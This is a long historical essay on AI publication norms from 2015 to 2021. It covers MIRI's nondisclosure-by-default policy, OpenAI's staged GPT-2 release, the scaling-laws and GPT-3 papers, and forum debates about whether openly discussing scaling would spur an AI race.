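On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. People concerned about AI risk often cite the remark as a confession. The writer of the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) took it as a retort, since Yudkowsky had recently blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity, but noted that other readers were unsure how to take it.

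Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky by crediting him with the outcome he most dreads, so "more than anyone else" deserves little weight. Hagey's and Mallaby's accounts support the separate claim about DeepMind. Altman can speak first-hand about his own interest in AGI, though not about everyone else's. His claim about OpenAI has the weakest support, because the emails show him and Musk worrying about Google and DeepMind but don't show them discussing Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could still have influenced them indirectly, through people who had absorbed his arguments.

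Even if the warnings did help start both companies, they may not have made things worse. Some forum readers think that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from a large company with no interest in safety, and that founders who at least worry are an improvement. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this, since much of the book traces the race to Altman's and Musk's own motives. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project, and OpenAI's founding ended that hope, although he might have failed anyway.

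### What MIRI decided in 2018

By 2018 MIRI had stopped running the summits and was concentrating on mathematical research. That November its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in an update written with colleagues that most of this research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice in computer science, where researchers publish results unless they have a reason to withhold them.

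Soares called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity, for example, and students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal. It was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. It wanted new foundations for machine learning that people could understand and direct from the outset. Soares said that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

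Soares used two analogies to explain how MIRI's insights might affect AI capabilities. Interval arithmetic uses upper and lower bounds to show how large the error in a calculation might be, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like that, he wanted to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort cat pictures on its own, but researchers relied on it in discovering machine learning. Insights of this kind might lead others to more powerful AI, so publishing them could do harm. Since it might take years to find out where an idea led, he favoured long delays before publishing.

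He added that this worry matters less if AGI is near. If existing methods are already close to producing it, new theory has little time to change how anyone builds AI and would mainly help make existing systems safe. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. By his reasoning, someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis and expects AGI soon has less reason to hide theoretical safety research, but might still worry about telling investors that scaling works, a question his policy didn't address.

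Soares also worried about the effect on researchers. He reported that many of them shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, because an idea that helps make AI safe may also help make it powerful. Trying to think only publishable thoughts meant avoiding many ideas, possibly including the best ones. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where members knew that nothing would be shared outside, people said that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. The evidence is thin, because Soares and his colleagues were describing their own thinking and didn't compare the work they produced. But the argument doesn't depend on the ideas being dangerous. Soares wrote that even when a fear proved silly, researchers benefited from being able to wait until publication to check it, instead of having to check it before telling a colleague.

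Focus was a smaller consideration in MIRI's decision. Soares observed that scientists have often done early work alone or far from others, which may have spared them from putting every thought into other people's terms, and that start-up founders praise working in secret for similar reasons. He also thought that MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to anybody else. Similarly, most scientists could safely skip Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations.

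The claim that nobody would use the work is in some tension with the claim that it might speed up AI. Soares's answer is that an idea no engineer wants this year may lead to another in five or ten years. MIRI had already been nervous about quite abstract results. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that before releasing logical induction, staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure it was not dangerous. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, and Soares noted that machine-learning researchers weren't using it.

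### What it cost, and who was exempt

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, and harder to raise money from donors who could not see the work. It would get less criticism from visitors and outside scholars, and other safety researchers would lose insights that might have been useful to them. Keeping secrets also takes effort and strains friendships. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but he expected the other drawbacks to be felt in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it thought other people were doing enough outreach. Soares also acknowledged that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely it is that someone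 has wasted effort rediscovering it.

MIRI could release a result to everyone, share it with other closed safety groups, or share it with a project it trusted to put the common good first. Soares wrote that an idea would leave the closed rooms only after a slow process and with "everyone's active support". Since one person could block publication, this rule was likely to keep useful results hidden. Soares could accept that more easily than most research directors, because he thought early results were of little use to outsiders.

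Individual researchers could also negotiate exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship with Christiano at OpenAI, announced that his research would remain public by default, and that he and MIRI had agreed his agenda was "a reasonable exception". He studied whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it on. He thought progress needed collaboration with the wider machine-learning field, and he promised to review his results for possible harm before publishing them. One reply to his announcement described MIRI's policy as milder than Soares's text suggests. It said that if every researcher on a project thinks the work should obviously be public, then it should be, with no bureaucracy, and that the policy was for people who felt uneasy and did not want to decide too early.

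### How others received it

Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called the decision the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about what happens when an organisation takes it.

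Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the announcement on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), and the response there was mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought that being closed by default was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field, but sensible for an institute that had given up both to concentrate on research. Davidmanheim, a commenter interested in biosecurity, recognised the mental walls that Soares described. People in that field avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack, in case they prompt someone to try one, and he thought that keeping thought and speech apart had a real drawback.

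The objections came from people who would lose access to MIRI's research. Donald Hobson said that many future researchers were still students, who learned to think about the problem by reading MIRI's work, and he suggested putting even rough notes online once MIRI was confident that they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI systems do, said that duplicating MIRI's private results would be frustrating. Both accepted that some secrecy could be justified. Later critics were more hostile and complained that secrecy was harming the whole field's judgment. MIRI itself eventually turned to public campaigning.

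A commenter called rk asked whether someone unsure between MIRI's view of AI and Christiano's could sensibly support both. If AGI needs deep new insights, safety research may uncover some of them, and researchers should share it cautiously. If developers can reach AGI with methods much like today's, work on making those systems safe reveals less. Rk thought the two positions were consistent, and they are. Together they imply that the right publication rule depends partly on whether scaling works.

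OpenAI had addressed publication seven months before MIRI did. In its April 2018 charter, it wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but it gave no date and no test for deciding what to withhold. MIRI had already changed its publishing default, whereas Clark told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on its intention.

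The emails show that the idea was older than the charter. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Two months later a correspondent sent Musk an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, which argued that open AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, summarized the worry for Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. If AI improved very suddenly and an unsafe system were easier to build than a safe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that it would make sense to be less open as AGI got closer, and that "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI must share its science. For the time being, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment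 purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

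## OpenAI's bet on scaling and its publication, 2017 to May 2020

In 2018 OpenAI expected that growing safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The next year it held back a trained language model for nine months because people might misuse it. By May 2020 it had published the best evidence so far that larger models work better, along with much of the method for building them. Someone worried mainly about a race to AGI would have had more reason to withhold that evidence than the language model.

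### What was public before 2020

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had already reported in December 2017 that the benefit of extra data follows a predictable curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading designs for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on samples that roughly doubled in size at each step, letting the models grow with the data. In all four fields the error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a given number cuts the error by the same percentage anywhere on the curve. By their fitted curves, ten times as much data would cut the translation model's errors by about a quarter and the speech model's by about half.

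Better model designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in design often depends on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can use the curves to estimate how much data and compute it will need to reach a given accuracy. They expected improvement to stop once a model had learned all it could from the data, but they had not reached that point in any real application.

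Others had seen similar patterns. Hestness and colleagues cited a 2016 speech recognition paper. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, had since moved to OpenAI and later guided scaling research there. *Machine Learning Scaling*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists image-recognition papers from 2015 onwards with comparable results.

In May 2018, a month after OpenAI published its charter, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez measured the compute behind well-known AI results. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez gave safety as the reason to pay attention, arguing that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once, and that policymakers needed foresight.

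An executive could also conclude from the same post that there was plenty of room to spend more on compute. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that within many fields more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. They estimated that the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They thanked Grace, who had studied Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret, for her help with the post, but they did not discuss whether an executive might act on it.

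People who forecast AI progress used the figures immediately. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) repeated them the next day, with a note that nobody there had checked the calculations. That summer, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such fast growth would soon make experiments unaffordable. Growth did slow. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 arithmetic operations). Gwern pointed out that this was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind had announced in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a record run in May 2020 would have used about 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

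### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

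OpenAI used the delay to look for signs of harm. It gave researchers at four academic institutions access to GPT-2 to study how people react to machine-written text, how to detect it, how extremists might use it and what biases it contains. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no evidence that anyone was doing so, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the announcement had prompted their interest. If so, OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard. They also acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to watch, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that they weren't misusing GPT-2.

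Outsiders could build GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. By OpenAI's account, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a similar model in August 2019, partly to prove that students could do it. The public had a comparable model about three months before OpenAI released its own. Leahy's restraint did not prevent this, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

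Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Afterwards it was largely unable to learn how far attempts to replicate the model had got, because researchers usually keep unfinished work private. Szilard and Joliot had also had trouble finding out what others were doing. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up ways to tell one another about unfinished work, since the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide.

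They also concluded that "security through obscurity" could not work for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described it and released smaller versions, and a motivated group could reproduce the rest. They thought staged release mainly affected people of low or moderate skill and gave researchers and the public time to adapt. They were judging their own employer's policy, and they could not compare it with what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

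Withholding a trained model can hinder a spammer who lacks the money or skill to train one, but it does little to hinder a rival laboratory, which has engineers and chips and mostly needs to know that a larger model is worth the cost. OpenAI gave its rivals that information while explaining its precautions. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it had staggered the releases because performance tends to improve with model size. To slow its rivals, OpenAI would have had to withhold the result as well as the model, but its stated reasons for the staged release concerned misuse.

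### What the scaling laws gave a competitor

Two months after it released the full GPT-2, OpenAI published formulas that another company could use to plan a larger model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, varying their size, shape, data and compute. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell along a power law as size, data or compute grew, provided the other two were not limiting performance.

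Their paper contained several findings that an engineering team could use directly. One was that varying the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A team could therefore avoid an expensive search for the ideal shape before a large run.

They also calculated that the best use of ten times as much compute was to train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. Developers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a team could reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping much earlier. Because the early part of a training run predicts the rest, a team could also estimate the final result of a long run before paying for all of it.

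Only some of this was new. Kaplan and colleagues named the Baidu paper among the closest earlier work, and noted that another paper with similar predictions had appeared after they completed their own work. Baidu's and OpenAI's recipes also conflicted, since the amount of data had to grow faster than the model in Baidu's experiments but could grow more slowly in OpenAI's. Developers later found that OpenAI's recipe used too little data, and they trained smaller models on several times as much text. Anyone who followed OpenAI's advice would still have built a larger model than before, but not the best one for the money.

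### The GPT-3 fit

GPT-3 tested whether the power law held for much larger models. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fitted a curve relating loss to training compute:

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days and *L* is the loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

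For GPT-3, *C* is 3,640, so the loss is 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.048), or about 0.72, which brings it to 1.24. The table shows the steps between. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens. The last column scales up Gwern's estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3 and assumes prices stay at 2020 levels.

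| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 18% | $5 million |
| 10 | 1.55 | 21% | $50 million |
| 100 | 1.39 | 25% | $500 million |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 29% | $5 billion |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about a tenth. At this rate, halving GPT-3's loss would take nearly two million times its compute. Though these gains are small for the compute used, a funder can estimate them in advance. Researchers can train a series of cheap models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss an expensive model should reach. Without that prediction, an executive who approved $50 million for a training run would be relying on the researchers' intuition. If the model does worse than predicted, the executive has reason to suspect a fault in the run or a limit to the method.

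GPT-3 was a demanding test of such predictions. Brown and colleagues extended the trend to about 100 times as much compute and found at most a slight departure from it. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to much smaller models predicts a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute and 1.25 for a thousand times as much. But the two groups measured loss on different text, so the formula's close agreement with GPT-3's result may be partly luck.

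The bottom rows of the table are much less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe adds text so slowly that the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. GPT-3 was already within that range and showed no obvious sign of a breakdown, but a run a thousand times larger would be far above it.

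A pure power law also can't continue forever, because no model can predict human writing perfectly. Later researchers added a constant to their formulas to represent the loss that no amount of compute removes. This constant changes how large an improvement looks. If the unavoidable loss were 1.0, for example, a fall from 1.73 to 1.24 would remove two-thirds of the avoidable loss. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a small decrease towards this minimum might bring a significant gain in quality.

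### What the loss leaves out

The formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability, and compared it to economic growth, which doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum analysis, had to fit a separate trend between loss and test scores to predict the scores of later models.

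Brown and colleagues focused mostly on what GPT-3 could do. Researchers had usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put examples, typically 10 to 100, in its input, a method they called few-shot learning. A company that could rely on this method would need one large model instead of a new dataset for every task, and a funder might value that more than a lower loss.

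On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, the examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's by 10, to 86 per cent, 18 points above the previous record. Critics had recently noticed that a 17-billion-parameter model gained only 1.5 points on the test over a predecessor half its size, and had written that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". But a GPT-3 model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the 17-billion-parameter model when given examples. The apparent plateau was therefore partly a result of how researchers had presented the test to the models.

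GPT-3's other results were mixed. When given examples, it answered 71 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, more than a specially trained system that could look things up. On another set of factual questions it scored 30 per cent, while specially trained systems scored roughly 35 to 45 per cent. It also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gwern thought that the standard tests missed much of what was new, and that GPT-3's scores on several of them would not have led a reader to expect the humour and creativity of its writing.

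### What the GPT-3 paper disclosed, and why OpenAI published it

Brown and colleagues gave enough detail for a well-funded team to plan a similar model. They listed the depth, width, batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and learning rate (how large the adjustments are) for all eight models they trained. They said GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2. About 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix came from filtered web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive, and 22 per cent from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The rest came from books and Wikipedia. They also described how they removed duplicates and split the model across many chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

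Brown and colleagues even reported that a fault in their filter had left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. A team planning a similar run could learn from this to check its filter first. But they identified the two book collections only as Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI did not release the trained parameters.

Rivals were already building larger models. Nvidia had reached 8 billion parameters, Google 11 billion and Microsoft 17 billion, so they knew that size helps. GPT-3 showed them that the trend continued at ten times the size of Microsoft's model. Even Gwern, who had followed the subject closely, had thought that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. The paper probably had the most effect on people like him who knew the earlier evidence but doubted that the trend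 would last.

OpenAI gave only a partial explanation for publishing. Brown and colleagues hoped to "stimulate study of few-shot learning" and to draw attention to where models still failed. Kaplan and colleagues wanted others to test the scaling laws on images, audio and video, and to find a theory that explained them. These ordinary scientific reasons don't address the possible benefit to competitors. Recruitment may have mattered too. Sutskever had given it as a reason for openness in 2016, and *AI and compute* ended with an invitation to join OpenAI. GPT-2 might also have persuaded OpenAI that others would soon reproduce whatever it withheld, though GPT-2 was a model that students could copy, not one costing millions of dollars.

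Some people who worried about AI risk knew of the results before they were published. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Christiano, Clark, Ajeya Cotra (a researcher who studied AI timelines) and others for discussions and feedback on drafts. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether any of them questioned publication.

OpenAI did not promote the GPT-3 paper the way it had promoted GPT-2. According to Gwern, it released the paper without a blog post or a media campaign, and researchers showed remarkably little interest. GPT-3 drew wider notice only after OpenAI let some outsiders use it.

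## The argument over GPT-3: whether to say openly that scaling works, 2020 to 2021

The GPT-3 paper was public from May 2020, but few readers concluded that somebody would soon train a model a hundred times larger. That summer Gwern, in his essay on the scaling hypothesis, and Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, publicly explained why a company could do so. Some of their readers worried that these explanations would persuade OpenAI's competitors to try to catch up.

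### Why Gwern expected no race

Gwern described OpenAI as a start-up betting on "an important truth which is a secret", namely that the scaling hypothesis was true. OpenAI had published its evidence, so this remained a secret only because other people didn't believe it. Gwern placed Wiener's passage on the atomic bomb next to a remark by Sutskever that neural networks had needed data, compute, and the conviction that existing methods would work with enough of both.

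OpenAI's staff had gained some of that conviction from their own work. In an interview that Gwern quotes, Wojciech Zaremba, another of its founders, said some colleagues had once thought reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, might be a dead end. Then the company tried it on the video game Dota 2, and existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale. Competitors could read about the result, but they hadn't had the experience of doubting the method and then seeing it work.

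Gwern thought Google had the chips, the money and the people to overtake OpenAI, but no vision. Google Brain, one of its two AI laboratories, mostly cared about methods it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind, the other, believed in what he called the weak scaling hypothesis. It expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's abilities one at a time, finding the right algorithm for each before making it larger. It would spend heavily on a design that had already solved a hard problem, as it had with Go, but wouldn't risk the company on size alone. Gwern thought DeepMind was in no hurry because it believed its staff and private code would be very hard to match.

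OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own method, so it would be no worse off if scaling failed. It also lacked a rich parent company, and Gwern thought this was why it had created a subsidiary that could take investment. Each success would then help pay for a larger model.

He wrote that competitors could copy all this fairly easily, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions" and wouldn't admit their mistake until it was too late. He didn't expect governments to step in either, since the US military did not let its developers use the standard machine-learning software. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the paper appeared, he noted that nobody else had published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's. He was watching for newcomers beyond the organisations already interested in large models. One of those was EleutherAI, a volunteer group that included Connor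 Leahy, the student who had held back his copy of GPT-2.

Laboratories could train models in private, so the absence of published models was weak evidence about what they were doing. One of Jones's readers suggested in July 2020 that a company close to AGI would have good reasons not to announce it. Two years later Gwern himself judged that DeepMind had turned to scaling fairly quickly, based on when it had apparently started work on Gopher, one of its large language models.

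Gwern's essay could do little harm if he was right that competitors were too stubborn to learn from GPT-3, because an essay was unlikely to persuade people the model had not. If he was wrong, the essay could have helped them by explaining clearly what they were missing.

He was more cautious about how near AGI might be. In a footnote he guessed, from few measurements, that people predict text with about half of GPT-3's error. By OpenAI's formula, a model would need roughly two million times GPT-3's compute to match that. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would train such a model around 2027, and he thought this result was a good reason to doubt that the doubling would last.

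Gwern also estimated that such a model would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020, but would cost about $1 billion by 2038 if the price of a given level of performance halved every 16 months. He called the extrapolation irresponsible. A model that predicts text as well as a person may also still be unable to do most of a person's work. But a reader who wanted a date could have taken either date from the essay.

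### Jones's sums

Jones published *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) on LessWrong on 27 July. He defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world on a very large scale) for quite some time but haven't, because nobody realised it was possible. When somebody finally tries, the system is far more capable than anyone expected. He feared that the world was already in an overhang, and that GPT-3 would lead companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger within months.

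He argued mainly from budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour, and noted that Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market. Then he went through the obstacles that might stop a much larger model.

| Possible obstacle | Jones's estimate | Did he expect it to stop a larger model? |
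|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 billion or more for 100 times GPT-3, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects | No |
| Text | 10 trillion tokens for 1,000 times the compute, fewer than the words in all published books | No |
| Networking | 500,000 chips to connect instead of 500 | Possibly; he did not know enough to say |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 needed about 1% of the data-centre chips that Nvidia sold in a quarter | Perhaps for some months, if several companies tried at once |
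| Cost of use | $2 a page for a model 1,000 times larger | No |
| Competition | Profits fall if many companies sell similar models | Not while there was human work to replace |

By these figures, a single model 100 times larger would have needed about as many chips as Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. His timescale of months was therefore optimistic, even if executives had been convinced immediately. He had allowed for a chip shortage, but only if several projects ran at the same time.

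Jones later had doubts about competition too. In an exchange in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, he told Ajeya Cotra that his expectations about spending were "strangely bimodal". If one company could keep others out of the market, it could reinvest what it earned by replacing human labour, and $1 billion for a single training run seemed plausible. If the service was easy to copy, the case for spending that much was much weaker. Cotra, who had written a report on AI timelines, thought the industry could end up anywhere between monopoly and perfect competition, and that a few large firms were most likely. If Jones was right, publicity encouraged investment by showing more companies that scaling worked, but also discouraged it by making each of them less likely to have the market to itself.

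An overhang is a reason to speak openly about scaling as well as a reason to worry. If nobody trains large models while chips get cheaper, the first organisation to try can make a bigger jump, and everyone else gets less warning. Jones was replying to a commenter who thought that GPT-3 at least made an overhang less likely. Gwern pointed out that the hardware used to train a neural network can then run thousands of copies of it, so the jump continues after training. On this view, silence about scaling in 2020 could have made a later discovery more dangerous. But the argument holds only if somebody would eventually have discovered that scaling works, and if a slower approach with more warning is worth the years that might be lost.

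### The objection in the comments

Under Jones's post, Gwern explained Google's inaction in nearly the same words he used in his essay. One reader thanked him and said he would share the comment elsewhere, including on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and investors. Another replied, "I'm not sure it's good for this comment to get a lot of attention?" This reader thought that OpenAI cared more about the public good than most AI research groups, and that Gwern had in effect written a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with it.

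MIRI's secrecy was meant to keep its own ideas from speeding up AI, whereas this reader wanted to protect the lead of OpenAI, which had released the evidence. Someone who trusted OpenAI less would have had less reason to object.

Jones answered that executives did not need Gwern to tell them. A competitor's executives would ask why OpenAI had an ability they lacked, and he would have been very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already arguing about it. He was more puzzled that OpenAI had just opened GPT-3 to outside developers, which showed everybody how good it was. He suggested that the company might have underestimated the reaction, thought the release was a cool thing to do, or wanted to show investors how it would make money.

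One commenter in the thread agreed that the thought was easy to have but doubted that having it would change much. The commenter's example was that any carmaker could have thought for 15 years that electric cars were the future, yet the traditional ones were very slow to switch. The example weakens the objection as well as Jones's answer, because a company that is slow to act on its own thoughts probably won't act on a forum comment either. By then the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had shared Gwern's comment on Twitter.

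Elsewhere in the thread, commenters were making arguments that an investor could use. One reader asked whether there was a better than 30 per cent chance that Google was right to hold back over the next five years. Jones said there was, but that it would be crazy not to spend $1 billion on the remaining 70 per cent chance of being first to market with a technology worth trillions. "VCs [venture capitalists] would sacrifice their firstborn for that kind of deal", he wrote. When another reader couldn't see what Google would do with GPT-3, a commenter replied that using it to summarise web pages and advertisements for Google's search business ought to be worth billions. Jones and the commenter were defending a forecast, not trying to promote a race, and the best defence was to explain why a company would want to invest.

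### The curator's reasons

Jones's post soon spread beyond the forum. It drew attention on Hacker News, and the technology news site Slashdot reprinted its opening under the same title. Some time later, a LessWrong curator selected it to be sent to more readers. The curator had worried about "infohazard-like risks" from promoting the idea of an overhang too much, especially that AI companies might act on it without concern for safety. After talking to others, the curator decided that the post added little risk. Jones asked what had led to that decision.

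The curator of *Are we in an AI overhang?* answered with several reasons for curating the post. An open conversation about an overhang would help people coordinate, and a good summary might give them a shared understanding. People in machine learning already held this view fairly often, so slightly reducing how many held it would make little difference. The post also paid more attention to safety than similar posts did, and probably more than its eventual replacement would. Curation mostly reached people who cared about safety, and the wider public had already seen the post on Hacker News, so in some sense "the cat is out of the bag".

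The claim that the view was already common in machine learning is hard to reconcile with Gwern's account that most of the field treated scaling with contempt. Both could be partly true if researchers accepted that larger models were affordable but the people who approved budgets did not. In that case, the number of researchers who already agreed would be a poor measure of the risk, which depended on whether an undecided executive would read the post.

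The point about safety is also weaker than it sounds. Jones opened by saying he was worried, but nearly all of the post is about budgets, chip prices and obstacles that a determined company could overcome. A reader at Google would have learned more from it about how feasible a large model was than about its dangers.

The last two reasons were sound, but they justified only the decision to curate, not the decision to publish in the first place. By the time the curator weighed the risk, Jones had published the post and others had shared it, so holding it back would mainly have kept it from the readers most concerned about safety. People could use the same reasoning to excuse every later repetition of a harmful idea. Under MIRI's rule, the decision came before release and needed the support of everyone involved. On an open forum, anyone could post before others had discussed the danger.

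### What the discussion gave safety researchers

The post also reached the readers the curator hoped for. Jones told them that much AI safety work seemed designed for "a hypothetical kind of AI" and would help less with the systems companies were actually building. He admitted he was in no position to criticise too loudly, because he had first noted a worry about AI in his diary that June, beside a link to a newsletter by Gwern.

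One commenter imagined a small safety organisation that had spent 2010 working out how to control larger versions of that year's best AI. Much of its work would have been useless, but early results might have attracted talent and money in time for deep learning. It might also have been widely mocked by 2015. Worst of all, it might have prompted others to take over its field. By the commenter's account, this happened in nanotechnology, where established academics pushed out the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and spent the federal money on ordinary materials science.

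Another listed reasons for researchers not to switch. Some would be much less productive in a new field, and some doubted that AGI would come from current methods. Others thought safety was so hopeless with those methods that they preferred to prepare for a world where AGI took longer. Researchers could have these serious disagreements only because someone had stated the case for scaling clearly.

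Commenters also checked Jones's calculations. He had mentioned in passing OpenAI's warning that its scaling laws might break down not far above GPT-3's compute. One commenter pointed out that this might leave almost no room for growth, and Jones said he found it strange that nobody else had brought it up. Someone argued in reply that letting the model read longer passages had probably raised the limit. A company with its own researchers could settle such a question by experiment, but people outside had to debate it in public, where companies could read the answers too.

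### The sceptics

Some who had studied the scaling laws closely thought the enthusiasts were wrong about what larger models would do. The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), made this case in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He drafted it in July and posted it unfinished in November, with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. He thought most people were either too frightened by scaling or not impressed enough.

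He broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps. First, more compute and data will keep lowering a model's error. Second, the error could keep falling until only the inherent unpredictability of human writing remains. Third, a model that reached that point would have a large fraction of all human abilities, because it would have to predict, for example, what the world's leading economists would say to one another in a debate. Fourth, models will gain intelligence fast enough along the way for this to matter soon. He accepted the first three steps and doubted the last. If a model needs ten times more compute to become noticeably smarter, somebody will soon pay for it, but if it needs far more than anyone can afford, the first three steps can be correct and still have no practical consequence.

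Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. Nost thought their few-shot tests could not show this, because the model has to work out what the researcher wants as well as do the task. Larger models improve at both, so their scores exaggerate their improvement at the task, even though the method may underestimate what any one model can do. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the tests did not reveal, or most of its added size had brought little improvement, and nost thought nobody knew which. He later qualified this after learning of a March 2021 paper with a better testing method, but he knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

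Gwern, who also distrusted the standard tests, drew the opposite conclusion and urged people to read samples of GPT-3's writing. Nost thought such impressions were easily biased, because readers who expect to find intelligence in a text may well find it.
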